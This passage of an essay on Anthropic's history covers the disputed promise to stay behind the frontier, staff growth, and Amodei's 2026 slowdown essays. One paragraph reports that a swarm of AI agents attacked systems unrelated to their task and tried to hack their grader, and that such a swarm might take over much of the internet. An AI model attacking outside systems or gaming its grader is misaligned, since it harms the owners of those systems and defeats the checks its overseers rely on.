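Some people who dealt with Amodei in those years thought he had promised that Anthropic would not lead the race. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in the first round, believed the company was committed to not significantly advancing the frontier with a release. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Gwern understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would offer the public only the second-best and wait for somebody else to release a stronger model first. A critic of Anthropic has since reported that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who invested in 2022, had understood the same thing.

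None of them has published a written promise. In public, the Amodeis had made only the looser statement that Anthropic should not race ahead and needed models reasonably close to the best. Still, the company's behaviour fitted the stricter version for a while. It withheld the first Claude until after ChatGPT came out, and Claude 2, released in 2023, was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Perrigo writes that it was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The release dismayed people who had heard about the supposed promise. Others replied that the advance was small, because Claude 3 did much better than GPT-4 on only one well-known test, a set of very hard science questions, and scored below a newer version of GPT-4 on several others.

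Anthropic's employees answered more fully than the company did. One wrote that the strategy had never been so definite. As he understood it, the company thought carefully about when to release models, and it advanced AI's abilities only for the sake of safety work. He added that by 2024 the strategy rested on the responsible scaling policy, and that Anthropic would build and release models only within the policy's limits. Several others said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority in practice a couple of years earlier, but never a commitment. Another employee reportedly remembered the idea as widespread inside the company in 2022. Critics asked Anthropic to say plainly whether its policy had changed, and were still asking in 2025.

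Perrigo interviewed Amodei and nine senior colleagues soon after the release. They saw no contradiction in being both the most cautious company and one of the most advanced. Amodei told him that how dangerous AI would be was "an empirical question", and that Anthropic had to build powerful systems to answer it. This is a reason to have such models, but it does not explain why the company had to sell them before anyone else did.

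Amodei most likely meant roughly what Moskovitz and Gwern heard, stated it more firmly than he should have, and gave it up when the market changed. Within six months of his conversation with Gwern, the company was telling investors about a model ten times better than any in existence. The cost of training would have been enough to cause the change. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, that frontier models in 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. Customers were unlikely to pay for that if they could get a better model elsewhere. He may instead have chosen reassuring words for people whose money or good opinion he needed, in which case his promises are weak evidence of what he wanted.

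If the intention was sincere, it counts against the idea that the founders set out to reach AGI before OpenAI. But they could still have feared that they would soon be unable to afford to enter the field, because a group with that fear could be content to stay slightly behind the leader once it had entered. The dispute has no bearing on whether distrust of Altman determined the timing of the founding.

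### From 50 people to thousands

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had reached the 50 people mentioned in Amodei's founding document and planned to keep growing. It had already announced in April, seven months before ChatGPT's release, that it would expand further that year. The later figures come from reporters and from Contrary Research, an investor's research site, which cites a number Amodei gave in November 2024.

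| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | About 14 | Perrigo |
| April 2022 | About 40 | Anthropic |
| Summer 2022 | About 50 | Perrigo |
| Summer 2023 | 160 | Long Yue |
| Spring 2024 | About 500 | Perrigo |
| November 2024 | About 950 | Contrary Research |
| August 2026 | More than 3,000 | Z Finance |

Anthropic's staff roughly tripled every year until 2024, both before and after ChatGPT, and then grew more slowly. Amodei said in 2024 that he had slowed hiring to keep standards high. The steady rate suggests that the race after ChatGPT was not the only reason the company outgrew its plan. But tripling a staff of 14 means hiring 28 people, which is normal for a start-up with over $100 million in the bank. Anthropic became a different kind of company later, when it grew from 160 people to thousands, and the need to keep up with OpenAI and Google is enough to explain that growth.

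Long Yue describes the office in the summer of 2023 as crowded with people obsessed with safety, who ate vegan sandwiches and had built a throne from empty drink cans. By the winter of 2025 the company occupied a tower with about a dozen guards at the entrance, and even employees needed special permission to enter the floor where it trained new models.

Urgency did become part of the company's culture. Z Finance reports that managers believed AI development was urgent and that they were responsible for it, which led to very intense working habits. One former employee said that people thought the exponential growth of AI would not last forever and saw their work as a chance that comes once in a civilisation. They believed their time was limited, but the opportunity they had in mind was much larger than the chance to start a company. The former employee did not say whether the founders had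 felt the same way in 2020. Somebody who often talked to the founders around the time of the split remembered a shared opposition to OpenAI and above all to Altman, whom they seriously expected to bring about the end of the world. In that account, the founders' distrust and their fear of AI were a single motive, which was not tied to any particular time.

### Slowing down in 2026

At the start of 2026, *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026) portrayed a company that "can't quite bring itself to slow down". By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. The company had already made some temporary changes to its own pace by the beginning of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were "a good first step", but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable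 pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

On 12 September, days after an employee resigned over safety, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress,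 and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work had not gone well enough by then. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

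It is uncertain how much the delay hurt the company. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Eleven days before the announcement, the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the essay, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay would harm the company much.

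StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, shared Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, where readers argued about it. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky because an employee would expose it. A third used rough odds to defend the company's general position, arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic leads and 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone but right to ask everyone to slow down together. Those odds would have justified entering the race in 2018 or 2023 just as well as in 2021.

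The 2026 slowdown is weak evidence of whether Amodei was in a hurry in 2020. He wrote that he had come to his view only "over the last few months", and both of his reasons arose that year. The training delay does resemble the decision of 2022, since in both cases Amodei held back a model, which he had not had the power to do at OpenAI. This fits the governance account of why he left, but a company about to depend on public investors and regulators also has commercial reasons to look careful.

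In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic grew out of the thinking behind the race to the top. He insisted that the phrase did not mean hurrying to finish safe AI before somebody else finished an unsafe kind, but he admitted that the approach works better for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way. He pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also set a good example from second place. Neither discussed why the company had to start in 2021.

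Amodei's September essay weakens one argument for founding Anthropic in 2021. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of the time were too simple to be worth studying. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Yet in 2022 he had said that models worth studying had existed for a couple of years, and he had withheld Claude partly to leave enough time for safety work. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because techniques developed on weak models may still work on strong ones, and Anthropic's early research on training helpful and harmless models was of that kind. But if another year of safety research was worth little in 2023, it was probably worth even less in 2021, and the founders would have lost little useful safety work by starting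 a year later.
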